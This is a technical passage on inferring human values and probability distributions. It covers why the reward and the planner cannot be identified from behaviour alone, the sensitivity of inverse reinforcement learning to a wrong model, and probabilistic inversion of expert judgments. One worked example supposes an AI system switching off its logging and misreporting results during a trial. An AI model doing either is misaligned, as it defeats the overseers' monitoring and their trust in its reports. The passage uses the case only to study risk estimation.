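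A plausible argument against the conjecture is that if people's behaviour comes from wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour may have to compute both. The intended pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

Even so, simplicity would not single it out. For any pair, the analyst can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. This takes only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is always about as simple as the original. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is more worrying because a system that pursued the reversed reward would consistently work against the person.

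The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as reversing a sign. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, although designing a language around the intended pair would assume the answer.

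Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs can still count as simple when the measure includes running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but not a pair that treats someone as perfectly rational in half of all situations and indifferent in the rest.

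An assistant can't rely on just any pair that correctly predicts the overseer's behaviour, because two such pairs may call for opposite kinds of help. Some critics object that the argument proves too much, because scientists also infer a pair, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, from a single history. But a physicist who only wants predictions can use any pair that gives the right ones.

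### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, which concern the reward or the planner and cannot be inferred from observation. They compare this to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

People do infer each other's preferences all the time. Stuart Russell gave the example of a game that Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed, but recalled trying to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failing because she missed the chance he had left her. Observers can tell the two cases apart only by using information that isn't in the moves, such as what they know about world champions, prize money and children.

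According to Armstrong, people usually agree about what someone wants because they share roughly the same built-in way of interpreting behaviour. These interpretations also help them predict behaviour well, but that doesn't show the interpretations are right, because the reversed pair makes exactly the same predictions. The shared assumptions are enough for everyday life, but Armstrong expects them to work less well in unfamiliar situations, which a powerful AI system might create.

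Developers often add such assumptions without noticing. To train a clickbait detector, for example, they collect headlines that people click on but would not want to read. To choose these headlines, they must first judge which clicks are mistakes.

Language models could supply the assumptions more systematically, since they learn from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. Armstrong tried this with GPT-3, an early model. He described Kasparov making a poor move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and the model answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When Armstrong described the same move in a game against Kasparov's young daughter, the model answered that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

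This is weak evidence, since the second prompt stated that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter. The newest models would no doubt handle much harder cases. But people would judge the answers by the same assumptions that the models had learned from people, so such a test can show that a model has picked up human assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct. An AI system would also have to connect the words to the world, so that, for example, it uses "flourishing" to mean what people mean by it.

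Another critic replied to Armstrong that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, because the way someone interprets other people is also a hidden procedure. An analyst who sees only their judgments faces the original problem again. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but thought both could be done by looking inside the person or program. The assumptions would also be reusable, since a method of interpretation could apply to everyone, while learning one person's values reveals little about the next person's.

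Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of looking inside an agent's program with a poker player called Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. In one version of her program, Alice calculates from the cards that she will probably win, and calls because she wants the money. In another, she judges from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and calls because she wants to flatter him. Both programs make the same move, but someone who reads the code can tell them apart, provided the variables mean what their names suggest.

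The contents of a brain aren't labelled. The critic pointed out that someone's brain also contains models of what other people want, so a researcher would have to decide which of the preferences found there are the person's own, and that decision is another normative assumption. The follow-up post *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* suggests that a few assumptions may be enough because people produce so much data about their values, but it presents this only as a feeling.

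### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

Analysts usually assume that people are roughly rational, which excludes the degenerate pairs but is never exactly true. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the standard models are harmless when data are unlimited. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter test, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

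| What the analyst assumes | What is really the case | What the inferred reward gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy choice | The same model with a different noise level | The order of all policies |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Another rule that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The optimal policies |
| Perfect optimality | Any other rule | Neither, for some rewards |
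| Any of these models with one discount factor or set of transition probabilities | The same model with a different one | Neither, for some rewards |

Assuming the wrong noise level changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but other wrong assumptions about how a judge chooses can also change the order. Suppose a judge values three answers in the order A, B, C, but picks A 60 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 30 percent, perhaps because C is written more confidently. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks A first but places C above B. This does no harm as long as A is available. If the judge picked C most often, the model would also get the best answer wrong, because it treats mistakes as random and so counts a common mistake as a preference.

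The assumption that the overseer always chooses optimally is the most fragile. Someone who makes random mistakes will eventually take every available action, and an analyst who makes this assumption must conclude that all the actions are equally good.

### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate found that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to nearly correct policies, though they had supposed in 2022 that it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that rank all policies in the same order are at distance 0, rewards that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1, and unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart. If the analyst's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the worst-case distance between the inferred reward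 and the true one is at least 0.5, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

Suppose a cleaning robot can go from its dock straight to the floor, which earns 1, or go through a hallway first, which earns nothing. The trip ends when it reaches the floor. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, but the analyst thinks it is 0.91. The analyst could then infer a reward of 1 for going straight to the floor, 182 for entering the hallway and −200 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.91, the hallway route has a return of

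182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0,

which fits the robot's behaviour perfectly. At 0.9, the return is 182 − 180 = 2, so the hallway looks better than going straight. The error stays hidden while the analyst plans in the same environment with 0.91, and appears when a system uses the inferred reward with the correct discount factor.

Errors about the environment work in a similar way. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that only 51 percent of its attempts to leave the dock succeed. It earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, an average of 0.51 per attempt. An analyst who thinks only half the attempts succeed could explain the same behaviour with rewards of −99 for a success and 100.02 for a failure, which would also average 0.51. At the true success rate, these rewards average about −1.5, so leaving the dock seems to be a mistake.

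Small changes in the observed behaviour can also reverse the conclusion. A judge who picks A 50.1 percent of the time has the opposite preference from one who picks it 49.9 percent of the time, and telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about a million comparisons. In this case the result is less serious than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, and confusing two nearly indifferent judges usually does them little harm.

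These are worst cases, and the extreme rewards in the examples are a reason for caution. If the analyst knew that every reward in the hallway example lay between −10 and 10, the wrong discount factor could change the value of the hallway route by at most 0.1, and going straight would still look better. Skalse and Abate note that such limits may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward lies within those limits.

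There is also some experimental evidence that a better model of the judge can be worth having even if it is imperfect. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that used many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Choosing a model of the judge

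If the analyst only needs to find the best option, a noisy-choice model is safer than one that assumes the judge never makes mistakes. Before relying on it, the analyst should check whether the judge makes some mistakes more often than not, because under the model those mistakes will look like preferences. Inferring a full ranking, or the size of a preference, requires a more accurate model of the judge.

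The discount factor needs more care than the noise level. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and much research suggests that people do not discount by a constant factor. The analyst can find the compatible set for each plausible discount factor and act only on conclusions that hold in every set. In the hallway example with limited rewards, "go straight to the floor" holds for discount factors of both 0.9 and 0.91.

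The analyst can also learn the planner from tasks where they already know what the judge wants, such as a game with a cash prize, and then use it to interpret the judge's choices elsewhere. This gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested ways of learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties.

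The analyst can also assume less about the judge. The framework that Lazzati and Metelli published in 2025 lets the analyst assume that a demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by at most t, without saying how or why. Suppose the cleaning robot goes to the floor and stays there, each step on the floor earns an unknown r between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The robot's return is 10r, and it could have earned 0 by staying at the dock. If the robot is perfectly rational, r must be at least 0, but if its return may fall short by up to 5, r could be as low as −0.5.

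If the robot may fall short by 10, every value of r from −1 to 1 fits, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it likes the floor. The analyst has to choose t on other grounds, because watching the robot can't show how far it falls short of a goal the analyst doesn't know.

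## Turning judgments into a probability distribution over a hidden quantity

In the methods so far, overseers choose, compare or rate things, and the analyst infers what they value. Overseers can also judge how likely something is. They may have no good basis for estimating how likely a system is to cause a disaster, but still be able to estimate how likely it is to fail a particular test. Probabilistic inversion uses estimates like these to calculate a probability distribution over the underlying hidden quantity.

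### Asking only about what could be measured

Engineers pioneered the method in the 1990s, when the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly studied two computer programs that predict the consequences of nuclear accidents. Many of the programs' inputs were uncertain, and there was little data on them. *Uncertainty Analysis Comes to Integrated Assessment Models for Climate Change…and Conversely* (Cooke, 2012) describes how nine panels of four to ten experts supplied the missing information. The organisers asked the experts only about the possible results of physical measurements or experiments, apart from questions about correlations.

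Kraan counts a quantity as observable if some physical procedure, even an impractical one, could determine its value. The width of a radioactive plume 30 kilometres from a damaged reactor is observable, although nobody would release radioactive material to measure it. Many of the numbers inside the programs are not, because they exist only as parts of a simplified formula. By the same rule, a safety researcher could estimate the probability that an AI system will switch off its logging during a specified trial, but not the system's "degree of misalignment".

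The rule also lets experts predict a measurement without accepting the analyst's model. They can use whatever theories or data they like, and analysts can later use the same predictions with a different model. The study also tested the experts on questions whose answers the analysts knew, which is only possible for quantities that someone can measure.

Before the study, program developers had usually chosen the probability distributions themselves. At the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, modellers had estimated how far a plume spreads sideways over 10 kilometres. The top of their 90 percent range was 1.46 times the bottom, while the independent experts' ratio was 11.7. For the peak concentration at the same distance, the ratios were 3 and 174. The comparison suggests that the developers had left out a great deal of uncertainty, although a wider range isn't necessarily more accurate.

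### The width of a plume

The programs calculate the width of a plume with a simple formula:

σ(z) = A · z^B.

Here z is the distance downwind in metres, and σ is the standard deviation of the concentration across the wind. A and B depend on how stable the atmosphere is. They have no physical meaning of their own, and even the unit of A changes with B, because A must be in metres to the power 1 − B for σ to be in metres. According to Cooke, nobody believes the formula is literally true, but the programs needed one that was quick to calculate.

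The organisers therefore asked eight experts about the width at five distances. For each distance, an expert gave a median and two other values, one with a 5 percent chance of being too high and one with a 95 percent chance. Kraan gives the results for neutral weather, averaged across the experts with equal weight, and calculates a distribution over A and B from them. The table compares the experts' averaged widths with the widths implied by that distribution.

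| Distance | Judged width in metres (5%, 50%, 95%) | Reproduced width in metres (5%, 50%, 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 33, 95, 195 | 34, 96, 194 |
| 1 km | 65, 172, 346 | 66, 174, 341 |
| 3 km | 175, 446, 1,040 | 177, 453, 1,030 |
| 10 km | 448, 1,220, 3,370 | 449, 1,260, 3,360 |
| 30 km | 1,100, 2,820, 8,250 | 1,110, 2,830, 8,170 |

No reproduced value is off by more than about 3 percent. In the calculated distribution, A has a median of 0.42 and a 90 percent range from 0.022 to 3.5, and B has a median of 0.86 and a range from 0.59 to 1.19. A and B have a rank correlation of −0.90. If B is high, the plume widens quickly with distance, so A has to be low for the widths to stay within the range the experts gave.

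This good fit doesn't show that the distribution is the right one. Kraan first used a background distribution in which all values of A within a certain region were equally likely. Kraan then repeated the calculation with one in which each order of magnitude was equally likely, so A was as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. The new distribution also matched the experts' widths, but the median of A fell from 0.42 to 0.17 and the median of B rose from 0.86 to 0.97.

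If an expert knew the exact width at two distances, A and B would be identifiable, because

log σ = log A + B log z

is a straight line and two points determine it. But the experts gave a separate distribution for each distance. Their answers don't show whether a plume that is unusually wide at 500 metres would also be unusually wide at 30 kilometres. Many distributions over A and B are therefore compatible with the same 15 numbers. The choice hardly matters for predicting widths at the five distances, but it could matter much further downwind.

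### Choosing among the solutions

Kraan writes T for the forward map, ν for the experts' distribution over the proxies and μ for the unknown distribution over the target. The task is to find a μ such that

μ(T⁻¹(B)) = ν(B) for every set B of proxy values.

T⁻¹(B) contains the targets that the forward map sends into B. If the experts think there is a 5 percent chance that the plume is less than 33 metres wide at 500 metres, then the pairs (A, B) that give such a width must have a total probability of 5 percent. The distribution that μ produces over the proxies, called its push-forward, must equal ν.

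There may be no solution. If A and B are positive, the formula never lets a plume get narrower as it travels. If an expert were certain that the plume was wider at 500 metres than at 1 kilometre, no distribution over A and B could reproduce that view. When there are many solutions, Kraan chooses the one closest to the background distribution λ, measuring closeness by relative information:

I(μ|λ) = Σ μ(x) log( μ(x) / λ(x) ).

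This is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Kraan and Bedford (2005), in *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, give two reasons for using it: it picks out one solution from many, and it makes the calculation numerically stable. Neither reason implies that the chosen solution is more likely to be true.

Let γ be the distribution over the proxies that the background predicts. Kraan assumes that γ gives some probability to everything the experts consider possible, along with some technical conditions. The closest solution then multiplies the background probability of each target x by a weight:

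μ(x) = λ(x) · ν(T(x)) / γ(T(x)).

The weight depends on x only through T(x), which is why the solution keeps the background's proportions within every compatible set.

For example, suppose a machine has a fault in part a, b or c, and a warning light comes on only if the fault is in a or b. The analyst's background probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which give the light a 50 percent chance of coming on. The experts put that chance at 80 percent. The analyst therefore multiplies the probabilities of a and b by 0.8/0.5 and that of c by 0.2/0.5, which gives 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. Part b is still one and a half times as likely to be faulty as part a.

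Kraan's proof splits the relative information into two parts:

I(μ|λ) = Σ ν(y) I(μ_y|λ_y) + I(ν|γ).

Here μ_y and λ_y are the probabilities within the compatible set for the proxy value y. The last term measures how much the experts disagree with the background's predictions, and is the same for every solution. The sum measures how much the analyst has changed the proportions within compatible sets, and is zero only if those proportions are unchanged. In the example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 would also reproduce the experts' 80 percent, but with relative information of 0.209, compared with 0.193 for the closest solution.

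### Two danger signs

The weight formula assumes that the experts have given a complete joint distribution over the proxies. Usually they judge each proxy separately, as with the plume, so the analyst has to fill in how the proxies are related. A case with only four possibilities shows how much the analyst's choice can matter.

Suppose an AI system is about to start a month-long trial. A panel of experts estimates the chances of two danger signs: 30 percent that the system switches off its own logging at least once, and 60 percent that it misreports a result at least once. The developer is most worried that it will do both, but didn't ask the panel how likely that is.

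The panel's answers are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.30 that both signs occur. The probability can't exceed 0.30 because that is the probability of sign 1. It can be 0 because the signs' probabilities, 0.30 and 0.60, add up to less than 1, so the signs might never occur together.

Iterative proportional fitting gives a single number. It starts from the analyst's background probabilities for the four possibilities and adjusts them to match one judgment at a time. Each adjustment may undo an earlier one, so the algorithm cycles through the judgments until the probabilities match them all. Cooke traces the algorithm to a 1937 paper by J. Kruithof, and others later rediscovered it. In 1975 Imre Csiszár showed that if a solution exists, the algorithm finds the one closest to the starting distribution.

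Suppose the analyst starts by giving each of the four possibilities a probability of 0.25, which makes the signs independent. To match the 30 percent judgment for sign 1, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the two possibilities that include sign 1 by 0.3/0.5 and the other two by 0.7/0.5. The analyst then does the same for the 60 percent judgment for sign 2, using 0.6/0.5 for the two possibilities that include it and 0.4/0.5 for the others. The distribution now matches both judgments, and the probability of both signs is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

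Another analyst might think that a system that shows one of these signs will probably show the other, and start with probabilities of 0.4 for both signs, 0.1 for each sign alone and 0.4 for neither.

| Step | Both signs | Only sign 1 | Only sign 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Match sign 1 to 30% | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.560 |
| Match sign 2 to 60% | 0.379 | 0.039 | 0.221 | 0.361 |
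| Match sign 1 again | 0.272 | 0.028 | 0.266 | 0.434 |
| Limit | 0.279 | 0.021 | 0.321 | 0.379 |

After the first round, sign 1 has a probability of 0.418 instead of 0.30, so the analyst has to continue. The probability of both signs settles at 0.28.

The experts' answers were the same in both calculations, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.28 comes entirely from the analysts. Each step of the algorithm leaves the following ratio unchanged:

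(both × neither) / (only sign 1 × only sign 2).

The ratio is 1 in the first background and 16 in the second, and both values are unchanged at the end. An analyst could get any answer strictly between 0 and 0.30 by choosing a different ratio.

An analyst who reports 0.18 or 0.28 should therefore also report the range from 0 to 0.30 and explain the choice of background. A better solution is to ask the panel how likely a system that switches off its logging is to also misreport a result. If the panel answered 90 percent, the probability of both would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, whatever the background. The nuclear study's questions about correlations had a similar purpose.

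### Three algorithms

With continuous quantities, the analyst first draws a large random sample from the background and runs the forward map on every member. Du, Kurowicka and Cooke (2006), in *Techniques for generic probabilistic inversion*, demonstrate this for the plume, using only the widths at 500 metres and 1 kilometre. They drew 10,000 pairs of A and B and calculated both widths for each pair. The experts' three numbers divide the possible widths at each distance into four intervals, so each pair falls into one of 16 cells. Iterative proportional fitting then reweights the cells, just as it did in the case of the two danger signs. (Analysts can do the same with rankings by treating each option's chance of getting a given rank as a judgment to match.)

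Before the fitting, 45 percent of the pairs were in the cell with the widest plumes at both distances. After 200 rounds, that cell's share was 4.8 percent. The experts allowed at most 5 percent, because they gave widths in the top interval a 5 percent chance at each distance.

PARFUM, short for "parameter fitting for uncertain models", is based on an idea of Cooke's. It finds a separate reweighting to match each judgment, then averages them. In the first danger-sign calculation, matching only sign 1 gives a 0.15 probability of both signs together, and matching only sign 2 gives 0.30, so PARFUM's answer is 0.225. PARFUM always produces an answer, but it may not fit the judgments. Here the averaged distribution gives sign 1 a probability of 40 percent and sign 2 55 percent.

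Du and colleagues improved PARFUM by repeating the averaging, using each average as the next starting point. When a solution exists, the process settles only on distributions that match all the judgments, but they may not be the closest such distributions to the background. In the danger-sign case, it settles at about 0.186 for both signs instead of 0.18.

PREJUDICE ("processing expert judgment into code parameters") was the algorithm behind the plume results in the table. It works in four steps:

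1. Combine the judged widths in different ways, such as the low value at 500 metres with the median at 1 kilometre, and discard physically impossible combinations.
2. For each remaining combination, find the A and B that come closest to producing those widths.
3. Draw samples from the regions around these pairs.
4. Find the weights that match all the judgments at once while staying as close as possible to the background.

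The original PARFUM combined low values only with low values, medians only with medians, and so on, so it searched a much smaller region. Its 90 percent range for A was 0.11 to 0.99 instead of 0.022 to 3.5, and its median width at 30 kilometres was 3,300 metres instead of the experts' 2,820.

Even PREJUDICE's results depend on where it searches. When Kraan ran it five times with different random selections of 50 combinations, the 95 percent point for A varied from 1.8 to 4.6. Kraan then developed a version that uses each solution to decide where to add samples. The searches in step 2 can be slow or impossible for complicated models, so Du and colleagues prefer to draw a large sample and only reweight it.

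### When the judgments do not fit the model

Du and colleagues report that in practice there is usually no exact solution. Suppose the forward map for the AI trial assumes that a system switches off its logging only if it also misreports a result, so sign 1 never occurs alone. But the experts put sign 1 at 60 percent and sign 2 at 30 percent. Iterative proportional fitting ends up alternating forever between a 60 percent probability of both signs, when it matches sign 1, and a 30 percent probability, when it matches sign 2, so the result depends on when the analyst stops. Repeated PARFUM settles at 45 percent, which divides the error evenly between the two judgments.

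The same problem arose in a study of how *Campylobacter* bacteria spread along a chicken processing line. Experts had judged six measurable quantities for each of several stages, and Du and colleagues tried to reproduce these judgments with 50,000 samples per stage. Neither algorithm succeeded. Iterative proportional fitting matched whichever quantity it had adjusted last and did badly on others, while PARFUM seemed to spread the errors more evenly, although Du and colleagues didn't measure this. After trying more samples, they concluded that the experts' judgments did not really agree with the model.

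They recommend iterative proportional fitting when a solution exists and PARFUM when it doesn't. But an analyst who reports only PARFUM's 45 percent would hide the contradiction between the experts and the model. Cooke says the modeller should revise the model if no distribution reproduces the experts' uncertainty, and he considers such failures an important way of criticising models.

### How this differs from Bayesian updating

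The background distribution resembles a Bayesian prior, but probabilistic inversion reproduces an expert's probability, whereas Bayesian updating can treat that probability as evidence about the truth.

Suppose the background gives a danger sign a probability of 20 percent and an expert says 60 percent. Probabilistic inversion gives 60 percent. A simple Bayesian analyst might treat the expert's answer as evidence that favours the sign by 60 to 40, and multiply the prior odds by 1.5:

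(0.2 / 0.8) × 1.5 = 0.375,

which is a probability of 27 percent. If ten experts all said 60 percent and the analyst treated their answers as independent evidence, the odds would be multiplied by 1.5 ten times and the probability would rise to 94 percent. After inversion it would still be 60 percent.

When experts disagree, inversion reproduces a wider distribution. Suppose one expert thinks a plume will be about 60 metres wide and another thinks about 130, each with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Averaging their distributions with equal weight gives a distribution with two peaks. A Bayesian who treated their answers as independent measurements of one true width, with no prior preference for any width, would instead conclude that the width is about 95 metres, with a standard deviation of 7, even though both experts considered that width very unlikely.

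Which treatment is better depends on where the experts got their information. If all ten had read the same report, treating their answers as independent would count that report ten times. If each had run a separate experiment, inversion would leave out the extra evidence. A more careful Bayesian model could allow for shared information, but the analyst would have to estimate how much the experts' information overlaps.

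The methods also suit different kinds of uncertainty. Jiang, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Data-Consistent Inversion with Multiple Push-forward Constraints*, point out that the usual Bayesian posterior describes how plausible it is that one fixed set of parameters produced all the noisy data. If the quantity varies, as battery life does between cells from the same factory, a larger sample should reveal the variation more accurately instead of narrowing the answer to a single value. The analyst then wants to reproduce the observed distribution. By contrast, new measurements should eventually reduce an expert's uncertainty about a single unknown number. Kraan and Bedford note that an analyst can use the result of an inversion as a Bayesian prior and update it as measurements arrive.

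### Antarctic ice

Climate scientists also cannot yet measure how much Antarctica will add to sea levels this century. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change decided that the models were too uncertain to give a figure. Michael Oppenheimer, who has long worked with the panel, recalled in Kelly (2016), *New tool puts a consistent value on experts' uncertainty on climate change*, that the panel held the discussion largely behind closed doors and reached its decision without a traceable procedure. Oppenheimer, Christopher Little and Roger Cooke proposed a more formal approach in *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016), using probabilistic inversion to combine two recent analyses of Antarctic ice loss. They presented it as one of many possible methods. Claudia Tebaldi, a climate scientist who was not involved, thought it far more robust than experts'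 rough estimates, but told Kelly that research groups would need a collaborator with the skills to apply it.

In *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet*, Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017) followed inversion with Bayesian updating. They used a simple ice sheet model in which rapid disintegration begins once warming passes a threshold. A published assessment had implied that Antarctica would probably raise sea levels by 128 to 619 millimetres by 2100. The researchers first worked out which model parameters were consistent with this range, then updated the result with observations of the ice sheet from recent decades and the distant past. The table gives 90 percent ranges, calculated by treating every value in the published range as equally likely.

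| Evidence | Warming at which rapid loss begins | Antarctic contribution to sea level by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | −2.0 to 7.1 °C | Not reported |
| Expert assessment | −0.4 to 6.6 °C | 0.15 to 0.59 m |
| Observations | 1.5 to 7.0 °C | 0.03 to 0.75 m |
| Both | 1.8 to 5.6 °C | 0.15 to 0.58 m |

For the warming threshold, the observations rule out low values, and adding the expert assessment lowers the upper end. The sea-level forecast, however, is almost the same with the expert assessment alone as with both. Fuller and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts' view is consistent with the observations and the model. But the expert range was an input to the calculation, and the forecast largely reproduces it, so this agreement does not independently confirm the forecast.

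The published range came without probabilities, so the analysts also had to choose a probability distribution for it. With all the evidence included, the upper end of the sea-level forecast was 0.58 metres if every value in the range was equally likely, 0.55 metres with a bell curve, and 0.49 metres with a curve weighted towards lower values. The analysts' choice therefore changed the upper end by up to 9 centimetres, which would matter to someone designing a sea wall.

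Fuller and colleagues multiplied the background by the expert distribution instead of using any of the three algorithms, as in the Bayesian calculation that turned 60 percent into 27. This reproduces the experts' distribution exactly only if the background predicts every outcome equally often. They expected only an approximate match, and when they treated the range as uniform, they had to correct the sample afterwards to improve the fit.

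### Algorithms from 2026

Two recent papers extend iterative proportional fitting to continuous quantities and to several data sets collected separately. The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues applies Kraan's weight formula to each data set in turn and repeats the cycle. It also checks whether the starting distribution covers everything in the data. If it does, the average weight should be 1, but if the starting distribution never produces 20 percent of the observed outcomes, the average is only about 0.8. Jiang and colleagues suggest treating a deviation of more than about 0.1 as a warning.

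In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported a gap in their published proof that the algorithm converges. Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, had also criticised the proof. Older theorems assume that the proxies can vary in enough different combinations, but this assumption fails when there are more proxies than parameters. In the plume example, A and B determine all five widths, so most combinations of widths are impossible. Jiang and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a condition on the sequence of distributions that the algorithm produces, but an analyst would have trouble checking this condition in advance.

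Shi and Estep prove convergence differently, and one version of their result needs conditions only on the starting distribution. Both proofs assume that a solution exists, so they don't help with problems like the chicken processing line.

Shi and Estep also tested how much separate judgments can reveal about relationships between parameters. In a simulation, they recovered a distribution with two peaks, and the correlation between its parameters, from up to 12 distributions that each covered a single output. This was possible because each output depended on a different combination of the parameters, whereas each judgment in the danger-sign example concerned only one sign.

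They then applied the method to COVID-19 in 113 US counties with universities. They used early data from a surge to estimate how the parameters of a standard epidemic model varied between counties, then forecast the rest of the surge. The forecasts captured the overall trend and indicated how much counties would differ. The distribution they reproduced came from recorded infections and described real differences between counties. So unlike an expert's distribution, it did not depend on anyone's ability to judge probabilities.

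## Recovering values from rankings by two methods

Probabilistic inversion can also start from rankings. A panel of judges ranks several options, and the analyst counts how often each option comes first, second and so on. Preference learning can use the same data, because every ranking contains a set of comparisons.

In inversion, the analyst assumes that each judge ranks the options using a utility function, which gives every option a number. Since judges differ, the analyst estimates a distribution over utility functions. To do this, the analyst draws a large random sample of utility functions, works out the ranking each would produce, and reweights the sample until the rankings are as frequent as they are in the panel.

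In *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, Neslo and Cooke (2011) want a distribution rather than a single answer because no observation makes people's utilities converge, even though people can revise their probabilities when they see new evidence. They therefore call the search for one utility function for a whole group "a fool's errand".

### Two explanations of the same votes

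Suppose every judge on a large panel compares three options in pairs, and 70 percent prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer A to C.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one value for the whole panel, which means that odds multiply along a chain. Odds of 7 to 3 for A over B, and again for B over C, imply

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9

for A over C, or 84 percent instead of 60. Fitting the model to all three votes at once, with equal weight, doesn't help much. It then predicts 60, 60 and 70 percent, so the closest of the three votes comes out as the most lopsided.

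A distribution over rankings can match all three votes exactly. In fact many can, including these:

| Ranking | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Closest to equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 60% | 43.5% |
| A, C, B | 10% | 0% | 8.3% |
| B, A, C | 10% | 0% | 8.3% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 10% | 18.3% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 10% | 18.3% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 20% | 3.5% |

The last column gives the answer from inversion if the background distribution makes all six rankings equally likely. The votes alone show only that between 40 and 60 percent of the panel rank the options A, B, C. An analyst who needs to know more should ask the judges to rank all three options at once, and then count the rankings.

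*UNIBALANCE* (Cooke, 2008) describes a program that applies both methods to the same comparisons. In a demonstration with six policies, iterative proportional fitting matched all the panel's percentages to four decimal places after 100 rounds. PARFUM, which averages separate adjustments, needed 5,000 rounds for the same accuracy.

### When no set of rankings fits

Now suppose 90 percent of the panel prefer A to B, 90 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer A to C. At least 80 percent must hold both of the first two preferences. If everyone ranked the options consistently, those people would also prefer A to C, so the last figure would be at least 80 percent.

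Neslo (2011), in *Discrete Decisions with Model Validation using Probabilistic Inversion*, gives the general condition, which the economist Jacob Marschak proved. Three votes are compatible with some distribution over strict rankings exactly when

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The sum is 1.8 for the first set of votes and 2.1 for the second. A judge with a consistent ranking holds one or two of these three preferences, while a judge who goes round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, holds all three. The excess of 0.1 therefore means that at least 10 percent of the judges went round in a circle. (If different people voted on each pair, the excess could also come from differences between the groups.)

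With these votes, iterative proportional fitting never converges. Repeated PARFUM converges to 87, 87 and 75 percent, and Bradley-Terry fitting to 73, 73 and 87 percent. To notice the problem with either of the last two, an analyst would have to compare the predicted votes with the real ones, because the fitted values alone don't show it. Cooke warns that such contradictions are common when judges compare many pairs.

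Ties can mislead both methods. In an old puzzle that Neslo revisits, commuters choose between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, and every two-way vote is 50 to 50. Neslo's inversion predicts that a third of commuters would choose the car from all three if they care about the buses' colour, and half would if nobody cares. The votes look the same in both cases unless commuters can answer "no preference". Even if they do care, the votes are consistent with any share for the car from zero to a half, and the prediction of a third comes from the background distribution.

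### How much better one option is

Cooke assumes that all the judges would agree on one outcome better than every option and another worse than every option. These outcomes get utilities of 1 and 0, which puts the judges on a common scale. The background distribution usually makes each option's utility equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Neslo works out what follows for two options. If a share α of the panel prefers A to B, the mean utilities are

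(1 + α)/3 for A and (2 − α)/3 for B.

A vote of 60 to 40 for A gives mean utilities of 0.53 and 0.47. Inversion puts A ahead however strongly the minority feels, so it doesn't help with the panel whose minority cares ten times as much as its majority. A unanimous vote gives 0.67 and 0.33 even if A is only slightly better, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit to the same vote pushes the difference towards infinity. In both cases, the size of the gap comes from the analyst's assumptions. For example, with 80 percent for A, Neslo's means are 0.60 and 0.40, but they become about 0.66 and 0.36 if the analyst also requires the two utilities to be independent.

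Rankings become more informative once the analyst describes the options by measurable attributes. The usual model makes utility a weighted sum:

u_s(i) = Σ ω_sj c_ij.

Here c_ij is the score of option i on attribute j, and ω_sj is the weight judge s gives to attribute j. In Neslo's studies the weights are positive and add up to 1.

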